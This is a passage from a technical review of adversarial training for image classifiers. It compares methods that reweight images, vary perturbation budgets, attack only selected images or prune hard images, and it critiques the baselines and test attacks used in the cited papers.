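| Both terms, *b* = 0.1 | 53.52% | 48.17% |

Like GAIRAT, the confidence term alone raises accuracy against PGD and lowers it against AutoAttack, but the effect is milder. Adding a floor lowers accuracy against PGD and raises it against AutoAttack by almost a point. This fits the idea that guarded images need enough weight to keep the gradient informative.

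The full method is about as accurate as equal weights under AutoAttack. Its lead of 0.29 points is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.35. Across ten settings of *a* and *g*, PGD-100 accuracy varied from 54.38% to 56.68%, but AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 47.70% and 48.25%. VIR's gain of about five points against PGD therefore seems to reflect almost no real improvement in robustness.

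VIR does improve TRADES, by 2.71 points on the same network and dataset. The weights vary much less between images here, with *a* = 8, *g* = 3 and *b* = 1.6. If two images have the same Kullback–Leibler term of 0.5 but clean confidences of 0.1 and 0.9, the first gets 2.4 times the weight of the second, compared with about 170 times under the settings for standard training.

A floor of 1.6 also makes the whole penalty stronger. VIR multiplies a TRADES coefficient of 5 by the weight, so once reweighting begins, every image has a coefficient of at least 8. The unweighted baseline used 4 for ResNet-18 and 6 for WRN-34-10. A test with *a* = 1 helps to separate the effect of the stronger penalty from that of unequal weights. At that setting the two images have nearly equal weights of 1.97 and 1.63, yet AutoAttack accuracy was 50.08%, compared with 48.32% for plain TRADES and 51.03% for the full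 method. So about two-thirds of the gain appeared when the weights were nearly uniform. The stronger penalty is the most likely cause, and the unequal weights may have contributed the remaining percentage point.

### Which gains are larger than the noise?

The next table shows how AutoAttack accuracy changes, in percentage points, when each method replaces equal weights. The models in each comparison come from the same paper. The Wide ResNet is WRN-32-10 for MAIL and WRN-34-10 for VIR, and the other columns use ResNet-18.

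| Method | Applied to | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | standard | −0.7 | −1.4 | −5.5 | −2.3 | not tested |
| VIR | standard | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| MAIL | TRADES | +2.5 | +0.5 | +3.4 | −0.1 | not tested |
| VIR | TRADES | +2.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 | +1.4 | +1.9 |

Standard deviations across runs were mostly 0.2 to 0.5 points, over five runs for MAIL and four for VIR. By that measure, all of VIR's gains over TRADES are real, and so are MAIL's gains on SVHN and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. MAIL's 0.5-point gain with the Wide ResNet is borderline. VIR's effect on standard adversarial training is indistinguishable from zero, except perhaps on Tiny ImageNet.

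Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images. VIR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.03% to 64.31% with TRADES and from 62.42% to 62.95% with standard adversarial training. The second gain is small but several times the standard deviation, and clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points. This is the best result for reweighting standard adversarial training under AutoAttack in any of these papers.

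The uncertainty is larger than the variation between runs, because different teams get different baselines. For standard adversarial training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 44.90% and Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues measured 47.92%, although both used the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size. This three-point gap is larger than most of the gains in the table.

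The comparison with standard adversarial training also changes for MART, the earlier method that weights images by the model's confidence. In the 2021 tests, MART's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was 48.40%, 3.5 points above standard adversarial training. In the 2023 tests, it was 47.61%, 0.3 points below. Most of this change comes from the higher baseline, since MART's own accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

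The two papers also don't provide fully independent evidence. Several results for MAIL in the 2023 paper match the 2021 paper to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations. They match even in the Wide ResNet table, where the two papers used slightly different networks. The later team probably copied these figures, so they don't confirm the earlier measurements.

### Changing the perturbation budget instead of the weight

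Another way to treat images differently is to give each one its own perturbation budget. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian keep all weights equal and set the budget for image *i* to

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{a\,m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the probability margin on the clean image and ε is the usual 8/255. With *a* = 0.58, their setting for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image with a margin of 0.9 gets a budget of 13.5/255. An image on the boundary keeps 8/255, and a misclassified image with a margin of −0.5 gets 6/255. Guarded images therefore face stronger attacks and attackable ones weaker attacks, which is roughly the opposite of GAIRAT's priorities.

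They argue that a perturbation of fixed size raises the loss more on an image whose clean loss is high than on one that the model classifies confidently. Guarded images would then need larger perturbations to contribute as much to training. They present this as a theorem, but it can't hold for every network without further conditions, because a network's output could be constant around a misclassified image. It is plausible as a general tendency, since cross-entropy is nearly flat when the model is confident and correct.

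The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at the standard test budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Standard | With varied budgets | TRADES | With varied budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.95% | 49.96% | 48.96% | 50.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.92% | 54.16% | 53.06% | 54.38% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94% | 49.73% | 46.45% | 50.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.91% | 19.75% | 16.82% | 18.15% |

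All eight gains exceed one percentage point, with standard deviations below 0.3. Unlike reweighting, varied budgets clearly improve standard adversarial training, and they do so without a general loss of clean accuracy. With WRN-34-10, for example, clean accuracy rose from 86.21% to 86.82%. A second version of the method, which replaces the margin with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities are from the correct class's, gave similar results. Both versions also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images, from 53.92% to just over 56%.

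But the new method also trains with a budget of only 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, to make the later, larger perturbations easier to learn. The table therefore shows the combined effect of this schedule and the individual budgets. The average budget in the final epochs is probably above 8/255, because most training images have positive margins by then. A baseline with the same schedule and the same average budget, applied uniformly, would show how much varying the budget between images contributes.

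Giving each image its own perturbation budget doesn't always help, either. An earlier method, MMA, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image, so it also gives larger budgets to images that are harder to attack. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian tested it on WRN-34-10 and measured 44.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than seven points below standard adversarial training, although its accuracy under PGD-20 was a point higher. MMA keeps its perturbed images at the decision boundary, whereas the newer method lets the attack push them well past it.

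## Is it enough to attack only the most attackable points during training?

Attacking half of the training images, or even fewer, can give most of the robustness gained by attacking all of them. It is much less clear that the most attackable images are the best to attack. In the most careful comparison, choosing images at random worked about as well. Two later papers report a large advantage over random choice, but their baselines were much less robust than such models usually are.

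Selective adversarial training scores the images, runs PGD on those with the highest scores, and trains on the others unperturbed. Testing it requires two controls. One is a model trained with every image attacked, which shows how much robustness is lost by attacking fewer images. The other is trained with the same number of attacks on random images, which shows whether the score helped. Without the random control, an experiment can show that fewer attacks are enough, but not that the choice of images matters.

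### How much time could it save?

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, estimate the saving by counting passes through the network. PGD with *K* steps takes *K* passes, and updating the parameters takes one more. If the attack covers only a fraction ρ of the images, the speed-up is about

$$\frac{K+1}{\rho K+1}$$

With ten steps, attacking a quarter of the images makes training 3.1 times faster, and attacking half makes it 1.8 times faster. Real speedups are usually smaller, because the formula leaves out the time it takes to score the images and holds only if the hardware processes a few images as efficiently as a full batch.

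### Robustness spreads beyond the attacked images

Selective training can only work if the model becomes robust around the unperturbed images too, by learning from attacks on the others.

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, tested this by splitting the training set in two before training and attacking only the images in one part. They stopped each run near its peak robust accuracy and evaluated the model with AutoAttack, so robust overfitting and weak attacks are unlikely to have distorted the results.

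Their main experiments limit the L2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel value. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, this allows a change of about 2.3/255 in each. This is milder than the usual limit of 8/255, so the accuracies are higher. A ResNet-18 trained with every image attacked reached 69.0%.

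Losch and colleagues first attacked one class at a time during training. When they attacked only the cats, the model's robust accuracy on the other nine classes was 37.8%, compared with almost zero after ordinary training and an average of about 72% when they attacked every class. Attacking only the cats therefore gave roughly half of the full benefit. The benefit varied between classes, with a robust accuracy of 61% on cars but only 16% on deer.

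A likely reason for the transfer is that a network uses the same early layers for all classes. If it learns to ignore fragile pixel patterns in cats, it will partly ignore them in trucks too. But the transfer depends heavily on the attack's strength. With half the attack budget, the figure for cats rose to 58.0%, and with twice the budget it fell to 12.0%.

The choice of class also mattered. Attacking only cars gave a robust accuracy of just 17.1% on the other classes. Similarity between classes doesn't explain this, because attacking birds protected trucks better (56%) than attacking cars did (35%). Cats are among the hardest classes for an ordinary network, and cars are among the easiest.

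The attacked images don't have to belong to the original task. Losch and colleagues added 2,500 pictures of rodents to CIFAR-10 as an eleventh class and attacked only those. Robust accuracy on the ten original classes reached 33.3%, although the rodents made up less than 5% of the training set.

Robustness can also carry over to a different dataset. Losch and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 or on 200 classes from ImageNet, kept the learned features fixed, and trained a new classifier on them for another task. Attacking about 30% of the original images made the network almost as robust as attacking all of them, but only when the attacked images were given extra weight. When they attacked ten of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, balancing the total weight of the attacked and unattacked images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%.

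### Hardest images or random images?

To choose individual images, Losch and colleagues trained an ordinary network and measured how undecided it was about each training image. Their score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

averaged over the network's states at the end of every epoch. A network that splits its prediction evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, while one that is 90% sure of one class and 10% sure of another has an entropy of 0.33. They computed the ranking once, before adversarial training, and then attacked the images with the highest scores.

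| Share of CIFAR-10 attacked, hardest first | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 30% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 89.4% | 68.7% |
| 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking half of the images during training gave 96% of the robust accuracy reached by attacking all of them. Attacking only 10% gave three-quarters of the full robust accuracy, and clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher than when every image was attacked.

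But random selection did about as well as hardest-first selection at every size on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. Attacking the easiest images first was much worse. Losch and colleagues suspect that the diversity of the attacked images matters more than their closeness to the decision boundary. Their figures support this, since attacking 5,000 cats gave an overall robust accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 52.1% for the 5,000 hardest images from all classes.

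Choosing whole classes was a partial exception. On CIFAR-10, attacking the hardest classes first beat attacking randomly chosen classes until the selection grew to eight of the ten. On datasets with 100 or 200 classes, this advantage largely disappeared.

Two alternative scores did little better than entropy, so the choice of score may not be the problem. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy across the three scores ranged from 21.0% to 22.3% with 5,000 images attacked and from 38.0% to 38.8% with 25,000.

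A better objection is that this experiment selected images by hardness, not attackability. An image that is hard for an ordinary network isn't necessarily attackable for the robust network being trained, and a ranking fixed in advance can't reflect changes during training. The result is therefore stronger evidence against choosing hard images once than against choosing attackable ones afresh in every batch.

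Under the more common per-pixel budget of 8/255, robust accuracy dropped to 0% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when Losch and colleagues attacked only the hardest 10% of images during training. Attacking a random 10% or the easiest 10% did not cause this drop. They compare the failure to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the particular perturbations used in training but has no defence against other attacks. Using more and smaller PGD steps reduced the problem but did not remove it.

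### Giving safe images a weaker attack

Hua and colleagues score images with the current model and update the scores in every batch. They divide the images into three groups:

- Outliers, which the model misclassifies without an attack.
- Boundary images, which it classifies correctly until PGD changes them.
- Robust images, which it still classifies correctly after the attack.

They trained a small network on MNIST and switched off the attack for one group of images at a time to find out which groups need attacking. They sorted the images with a ten-step attack, which made the grouping accurate but saved no time. The baseline, which attacked every image with seven steps, reached 90.6% robust accuracy. Leaving the boundary images unperturbed kept robust accuracy below 40%. It was at most 89.2% when the robust images were left unperturbed. Leaving the outliers unperturbed raised robust accuracy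 by up to one percentage point over the baseline.

The collapse was predictable, so it is weaker evidence for prioritising attackable images than it seems. Early in training, an attack can succeed on nearly every image the model classifies correctly, so a rule that leaves all attackable images unperturbed removes the perturbations the model could learn from. The collapse shows that training needs some successful attacks, but not that it needs one on every boundary image or that a random sample would work badly.

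For practical use, Hua and colleagues replace the ten-step test with a score that takes almost no computation. They take the variance of the model's ten class probabilities on the clean image and make it negative if the prediction is wrong. A confident correct prediction scores close to 0.09, a correct prediction split almost evenly between two classes about 0.04, and a confident error close to −0.09. Images with negative scores are outliers. They use recent robust accuracy to decide how many of the highest-scoring images count as robust, and the rest count as boundary images.

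They then trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, giving the boundary images ten attack steps and the outliers none.

| Steps for robust images | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (standard TRADES, every image attacked) | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1 |
| 2 | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2 |
| 0 | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7 |

Attacking only the boundary images, about 26% of the total, lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points. Adding a two-step attack on each robust image recovered nearly all of that loss, and training was still more than twice as fast. So attacking only the most attackable images was not enough here, but the robust ones needed only a weak attack. Under PGD with 1,000 steps and five restarts, the two-step version reached 54.41% robust accuracy, compared with 54.49% for standard TRADES. Hua and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

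The method also worked with MART, which penalises misclassified images more heavily. PGD-20 accuracy rose from 57.39% to 58.74%, and training was 1.9 times faster. This is surprising, because in the experiments behind MART, leaving misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness. The results may differ because those experiments left the same images unperturbed throughout training, whereas Hua and colleagues start attacking an image as soon as the model learns to classify it correctly.

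They did not compare their choice with a random one. The closest comparison is with cutting the number of steps for every image. At the same measured speed-up of 3.0, two steps for every image gave a PGD-20 accuracy of 50.56%, while their method gave 55.93% with three steps for boundary images, two for robust images and none for outliers. The gap is large for such similar allocations of steps, but other differences between the two attacks, such as the step size, may account for part of it.

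### Choosing by noise or by loss

Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, look for "adversarially prone" images without gradients. They change every pixel value by a random amount of up to 60 brightness levels, and separately draw a few thin lines across the image. They do each three times and select the image if the predicted class changes. They repeat the search every four epochs, and it selects about 30–40% of the training set. Only every third training step uses attacked images, which all come from this selection. The other steps are ordinary training on the whole dataset.

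| Dataset and training attack | Robust accuracy, all attacked | Robust accuracy, selected images | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-step | 97.71% | 98.71% | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10, one-step | 86.10% | 85.46% | 1.98 |
| ImageNet, "free" adversarial training | 83.52% | 81.84% | 1.20 |

In the ImageNet figures, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. "Free" adversarial training saves time by using the same gradient to update both the perturbation and the parameters.

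These results are weak evidence even for the claim that fewer attacks suffice. Gupta and Narayan give the size of the test perturbations but do not name the attack. If they tested with the one-step attack they trained on, high accuracies would be unsurprising, because a network can overfit to that attack. They also had no random control, so the speed-up could come entirely from attacking in only a third of the steps. Random noise is a crude test of attackability, because a network can classify an image correctly after large random changes and still misclassify it after a small, well-aimed one.

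In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2022) attack every image in the batch with 20 steps of PGD, combine the clean and perturbed versions, and update the model using only the half with the highest cross-entropy loss. The selection therefore comes after the attack, which is the slowest part of training. Over 200 epochs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reduced training time by 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds.

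Mendonça and colleagues tested which perturbed images to learn from, not which images to attack. Training on the selected half of each batch gave about the same robust accuracy as training on the whole batch, and slightly higher clean accuracy. They also report better results than with a random mixture, but mainly on clean images, and they tested robustness only with PGD.

Selection that requires attacking images first can still save time if it is done rarely. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) also perturbs images before choosing among them, but it chooses again only every few epochs. Using loss to choose which images to remove from the training set altogether isn't reliably better than choosing at random, either. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, selecting by loss beat random selection on MNIST but did worse on CIFAR-10.

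### Choosing by margin

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, report a much larger benefit from choosing. Their main score is the margin on the clean image, computed from logits instead of probabilities:

$$m(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x)$$

In each batch, the method attacks a quarter of the images, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to 1/|*m*|, where *m* is the image's margin and a small constant prevents division by zero. If four images have margins of 0.5, 2, 8 and −8, their chances of being drawn first are 73%, 18%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Because the formula ignores the sign, a confidently misclassified image is as unlikely to be attacked as a confidently correct one. Unlike GAIRAT, the method therefore has some protection against mislabelled images.

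They choose images at random for the first two epochs, while margins are still unreliable. The training loss adds the average loss on the perturbed quarter to a weighted average of the clean loss on the whole batch. They also tested a second score that favours images whose effect on the parameters points in the same direction as the batch average.

| Images attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD-40 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-40 |
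|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.98% | 0.00% | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| Random 25% | 97.37% | 88.98% | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| 25% by gradient direction | 98.26% | 90.77% | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| 25% by margin | 98.11% | 91.25% | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 97.78% | 91.14% | 78.73% | 38.02% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing images by margin beat choosing them at random by ten points, and also beat attacking every image. Taken at face value, this is the clearest result in favour of prioritising attackable images.

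The baselines cast doubt on it. In the tests of reweighting methods, a ResNet-18 trained with every image attacked had a PGD-100 accuracy of about 49–52%. The figure of 38.02% is more than ten points lower, even though it was measured against an attack with fewer steps. Even the margin-based model's 40.25% is well below that range.

Attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy, as it did for Losch and colleagues. But the random control, which attacked a random quarter of the images, had a clean accuracy of 71.28%, more than seven points below the model trained with every image attacked. Something other than the choice of images may have worsened the control's results.

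The test attack may also have been weak. A network trained without any attacks usually has a robust accuracy close to zero at 8/255, but in this experiment it scored 11.55%. Ye and colleagues say they test with PGD-20 and AutoAttack, but their tables contain only PGD-40 results. Some reweighting methods gained several points against PGD and nothing against AutoAttack, so a PGD result alone can't show whether attacking only the most attackable points is enough.

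The time saving was also smaller than the "nearly" twofold reduction that Ye and colleagues claim. Training on CIFAR-10 took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, which is 1.29 times faster. Based on the number of passes, it should have been almost three times faster, even after allowing for the extra clean loss, so most of the theoretical saving was lost in practice.

### Choosing by local stability

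Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object that margin, loss and entropy describe the model only at the image itself. The model might be confident there and still change its output sharply a short distance away. Their score compares the logits for an image *x* with those for an altered copy *T*(*x*):

$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(T(x))\rVert_2}{\lVert x-T(x)\rVert_2+\eta}$$

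Here *f*(*x*) is the list of logits and η is a small constant. An augmentation scheme makes the copy by randomly flipping, shifting, distorting or partly erasing the image while keeping its label valid. If the logits move by 3 and the pixels by 12, the score is 0.25. Computing the score takes an extra forward pass on the altered copies but no attack. In each batch, Asante and colleagues attack the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores and train on the rest unperturbed.

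They support the score with a theorem, which states that a point can have as large a margin and as small a loss as we like while the model around it is as steep as we like. The proof constructs a classifier with two logits:

$$f_1(z)=A-n\,\langle z-x_0,u\rangle,\qquad f_2(z)=0$$

At $x_0$, the margin is *A* and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-A})$. Moving from $x_0$ in the direction *u* lowers the first logit by *n* per unit of distance. *A* and *n* can be chosen independently in the proof. With *A* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the loss is only about 0.00005, but the decision boundary is 0.01 away.

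The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that steepness is the better score. The distance to the boundary in this example is *A*/*n*, so attackability depends on both the margin and the steepness. A score based on steepness alone can fail too. The classifier in the proof is equally steep everywhere, so stability scores would differ only because of the direction in which each random alteration happened to move the image. Ranking by margin would order the correctly classified points exactly by their distance from the boundary.

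A second theorem states that the score cannot exceed the steepest slope in a neighbourhood that contains both *x* and *T*(*x*). This follows from the definition, because the score measures the slope between these two points. But flipping an image or erasing part of it usually changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the theorem covers a much larger neighbourhood than the attacker can use. A high score therefore need not mean that the model is unstable within the budget.

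The experiments used a small network on MNIST and a variant of ResNet-18 on the other datasets, with three runs each. The table gives PGD-50 accuracy with 20% of each batch selected. "Loss" is Mendonça and colleagues' method, which still attacks the whole batch, and "margin" is Ye and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Random | Loss | Margin | Local stability | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
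| MNIST | 91.82% | 89.19% | 91.60% | 93.52% | 93.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.95% | 29.52% | 31.92% | 38.49% | 36.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.22% | 13.21% | 12.83% | 18.27% | 14.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8.79% | 7.72% | 5.85% | 12.90% | 8.81% |

Selecting points by local stability beat random choice on every dataset, by 1.7 to 8.1 points. With 30% selected, the lead was 2.1 to 10.0 points. The margin score did not repeat its earlier success. It tied with random choice on CIFAR-10, did better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny ImageNet.

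PGD-50 was the only test attack, and the baselines are again far too low. In earlier tests, ResNet-18 trained with every image attacked reached AutoAttack accuracies of about 45–48% on CIFAR-10, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 18% on Tiny ImageNet. These are all higher than the best results for local stability, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The network trained without attacks also reached only 83.46% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that training was short, lacked the usual augmentation, or both.

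Augmentation matters here because the augmentation scheme used to compute the score was designed to improve adversarial training directly. If only one method trained on altered images, it would have an unfair advantage. The published algorithm uses the altered copies only to compute the score and trains on the originals. But Asante and colleagues do not state which augmentations, if any, they applied to the training images, or whether these were the same for every method.

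The training times suggest that the runs were not well matched. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, so training should take about equally long on each. It did with local stability, at 16.1 and 16.0 minutes, but attacking every image took 18.7 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.6 on CIFAR-100. If the CIFAR-10 baseline trained for fewer epochs, its accuracy would also be too low. The margin method took almost 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, five times as long as attacking every image, although it attacks only a fifth of them and its score takes little compute. The method itself can't explain the extra time, but inefficient code or a longer run could.

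Short training, rather than a better choice of images, might also explain why selective training beat attacking every image in both papers. Unperturbed images are easier to learn, so a model trained on fewer attacked images may make faster progress at first. In the longer runs by Losch and colleagues, robust accuracy rose with the share of images attacked and was highest when they attacked all of them.

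### Does choosing beat chance?

The table compares the methods by how they select images and how thoroughly their authors tested them.

| Method | Score | When computed | Share attacked | Result of random choice | Strongest test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | signed variance of probabilities | every batch | about 26–30% fully, roughly half weakly | not tested | PGD-1000 |
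| Mendonça and colleagues | loss after the attack | every batch | 100% | worse, mainly on clean images | PGD |
| Gupta and Narayan | change of class under noise or lines | every four epochs | 30–40%, in every third step | not tested | not named |
| Losch and colleagues | entropy of an ordinary network | once, before training | 10–100% | about equal | AutoAttack |
| Ye and colleagues | logit margin | every batch | 25% | 2.3–10.0 points lower | PGD-40 |
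| Asante and colleagues | local stability | every batch | 20–30% | 1.7–10.0 points lower | PGD-50 |

There is a good case for making fewer attacks during training. Losch and colleagues support it with AutoAttack results, and Hua and colleagues support it with a strong baseline and a measured speed-up of more than twofold. Neither result depends on the chosen images being better than random ones.

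The case for choosing attackable images is much weaker. Only Ye's and Asante's experiments show a large advantage over selecting individual images at random, and both need repeating with full-length training and AutoAttack. The only advantage over random selection that has been confirmed with AutoAttack came from attacking the hardest classes of CIFAR-10, and it largely vanished on datasets with more classes. For now, someone who wants to save computation could attack a random half of the images, which doesn't require scoring them and avoids the collapse that Losch and colleagues saw when they attacked only the hardest tenth.

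## Can leaving out the hardest points make a model more robust?

In experiments, networks trained only on difficult images are much less robust than networks trained on the same number of easy ones, which suggests that the most attackable images are not the most valuable part of a training set. Removing only the hardest images from the full training set has a much smaller effect. With early stopping, it raises robust accuracy by about one percentage point at best and usually lowers clean accuracy.

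Results on pruning also depend on the baseline. An easy subset can beat a random subset of the same size and still be worse than the full training set.

### Ten thousand easy, random or hard images

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They measure an image's difficulty by its loss under attack, averaged over all the epochs of a training run, and convert that average $\bar L$ into a rank:

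$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)>\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an image drawn at random from the training set. An image with *d* = 0.95 is harder than about 95% of the others. (The scale runs the other way in the 2021 version by Liu and colleagues, where the hardest images are close to 0.)

The ranking hardly depends on the network's architecture. Ranks from a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide ResNet, both trained for 200 epochs, differed by 0.03 on average, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. The type of training matters more, as ranks from ordinary training and from PGD training differed by 0.17. This supports the earlier objection to Losch and colleagues' ranking, which came from a network given ordinary training.

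The easiest images in each class look alike. The hardest ones are varied and untypical, and some are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues took the 1,000 easiest, 1,000 random or 1,000 hardest images from each class of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set of 10,000 for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and tested it on the whole test set. They present the results as learning curves, without exact accuracies, but the differences are clear:

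- With the easiest images, robust accuracy on the test set did not fall during training, so there was no robust overfitting.
- With random images, it peaked and then fell, as it does with the full training set.
- With the hardest images, it never rose much above guessing.

Poor optimisation does not explain the failure on the hardest images. Training until the network converged, lowering the learning rate and switching optimisers all left test accuracy close to chance. The same pattern appeared on SVHN with subsets of 20,000 images.

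The failure depends on attack strength. Networks trained on the hardest images without perturbations, or with a one-step attack, still learned to classify a fair share of the test set. When Liu and colleagues raised the PGD budget ε from 2/255 to 4/255 and 6/255, the drop in test accuracy late in training grew, both for networks trained on random images and for those trained on the hardest ones. Hard images are therefore useful in ordinary training but become harmful as ε grows.

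This is strong evidence against training on hard images alone, but such a training set is extreme because it lacks typical examples and concentrates labelling errors. If 1% of all CIFAR-10 labels were wrong and every mislabelled image fell in the hardest fifth, 5% of that fifth would be mislabelled. The same hard images might do less damage if mixed with the 40,000 easier ones.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added harder ones, 10,000 at a time, up to the full 50,000. The larger sets improved test accuracy, but only with early stopping. They conclude that simply removing hard images is not the best choice, and that training should use them according to their difficulty.

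### Why hard images could make a network easier to attack

Liu and colleagues support these results with two theoretical models. The simpler one is a linear classifier. Each group of data consists of two round clouds of points, one for each class, centred at a distance $r_k$ on either side of the origin. All groups lie along the same direction and have the same amount of noise, so a small $r_k$ makes a group hard. The classifier trains only on points from group *l*, and the test set is a mixture of all groups. Its error rate under an attack of L2 size ε is

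$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of group *k* in the test set, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The factor $g(r_l)$ measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one. It increases with $r_l$, so training on an easier group always gives a lower error.

The table illustrates the formula with invented values. The test set has one group at distance 2, and *g* is 0.5 after training on hard points and 0.9 after training on easy ones.

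| ε | Error after hard training | Error after easy training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 3.6% | 12.3 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.8 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 57.9% | 26.2 points |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3 points |

Liu and colleagues state as a corollary that the gap between the two error rates grows with ε. By their formula, this can't hold for every ε, since both rates approach 100% under a strong enough attack. It holds for values of ε at which the better classifier still works reasonably well, which are the ones that matter in practice.

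In this model, the growing difference also comes entirely from the attack at test time. Under an L2 attack, a linear classifier converges to the same maximum-margin direction for any training budget ε that still lets it separate the training points. So the model does not explain why training with a larger ε would itself cause more overfitting.

The theorem requires far more dimensions than training points (*m* > 10*n* log *n*, among other conditions). With that many dimensions, nearly every training point helps to fix the boundary, so the usual argument for favouring points near the boundary, that the others are redundant, no longer applies. The CIFAR-10 experiment does not meet this condition, since it had 10,000 images with 3,072 values each.

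The other model covers neural networks and gives the lower bound on steepness introduced earlier, which grows with a factor γ. In full, the factor is

$$\gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C$$

*C* is the mean squared error on the perturbed training points, and *h* measures how far the attack can move the network's output. σ² is the variance of the label for a given image, so it measures ambiguity. With labels of −1 and 1, σ² is 0.04 for an image whose label is positive 99% of the time and 0.36 for one whose label is positive 90% of the time. The bound applies only when γ is positive.

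A training set with groups of different difficulty has one such bound for each group, and the largest sets the network's minimum steepness. For example, ignoring *h* for simplicity, an easy group might have σ² = 0.04 and a hard group of the same size σ² = 0.36. Early in training, the error might be 0.01 on the easy group and 0.8 on the hard one, so the easy group gives γ = 0.03 and the hard group gives no bound. Once the network has memorised both groups and the error is 0.01 on each, the hard group gives γ = 0.35. The minimum steepness has then risen about twelvefold, which matches the late fall in robust accuracy on the test set.

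The proof assumes that the data come from several well-behaved distributions, each with some ambiguity in its labels. It therefore explains the harm from ambiguous or mislabelled images better than the harm from clear images near the boundary.

Liu and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the steepness of trained networks, because nobody can calculate it exactly for a ResNet-18. The table gives this bound, in units of 10,000, for the three sets of 10,000 images.

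| ε | Easiest | Random | Hardest | Hardest divided by easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.9 | 29.0 | 72.4 | 12 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 80.0 | 117.6 | 19 |
| 8/255 | 14.5 | 93.6 | 567.2 | 39 |

The direction of the result agrees with the theory, although a high upper bound doesn't prove that a network is steep. With L2 budgets, the ratio was around 20 and showed no clear trend. For a network trained on the full set, the estimate was close to the easy subset's early on and close to the hard subset's by the end.

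### Removing low-quality images from the training set

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, removed hard images in small steps and compared each result with random removal. They score an image by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the model classifies it correctly under attack:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\delta)=y\}\big|$$

*T* is the number of epochs and $f_t$ is the model at epoch *t*. An image that the model classifies correctly under attack in 120 of 160 epochs scores 0.75. The final ranking averages the ranks from ten PGD training runs to reduce noise. The lowest-ranked images are called low-quality only in relation to adversarial training. In ordinary training, the low-quality half of CIFAR-10 produced a more accurate network than the high-quality half.

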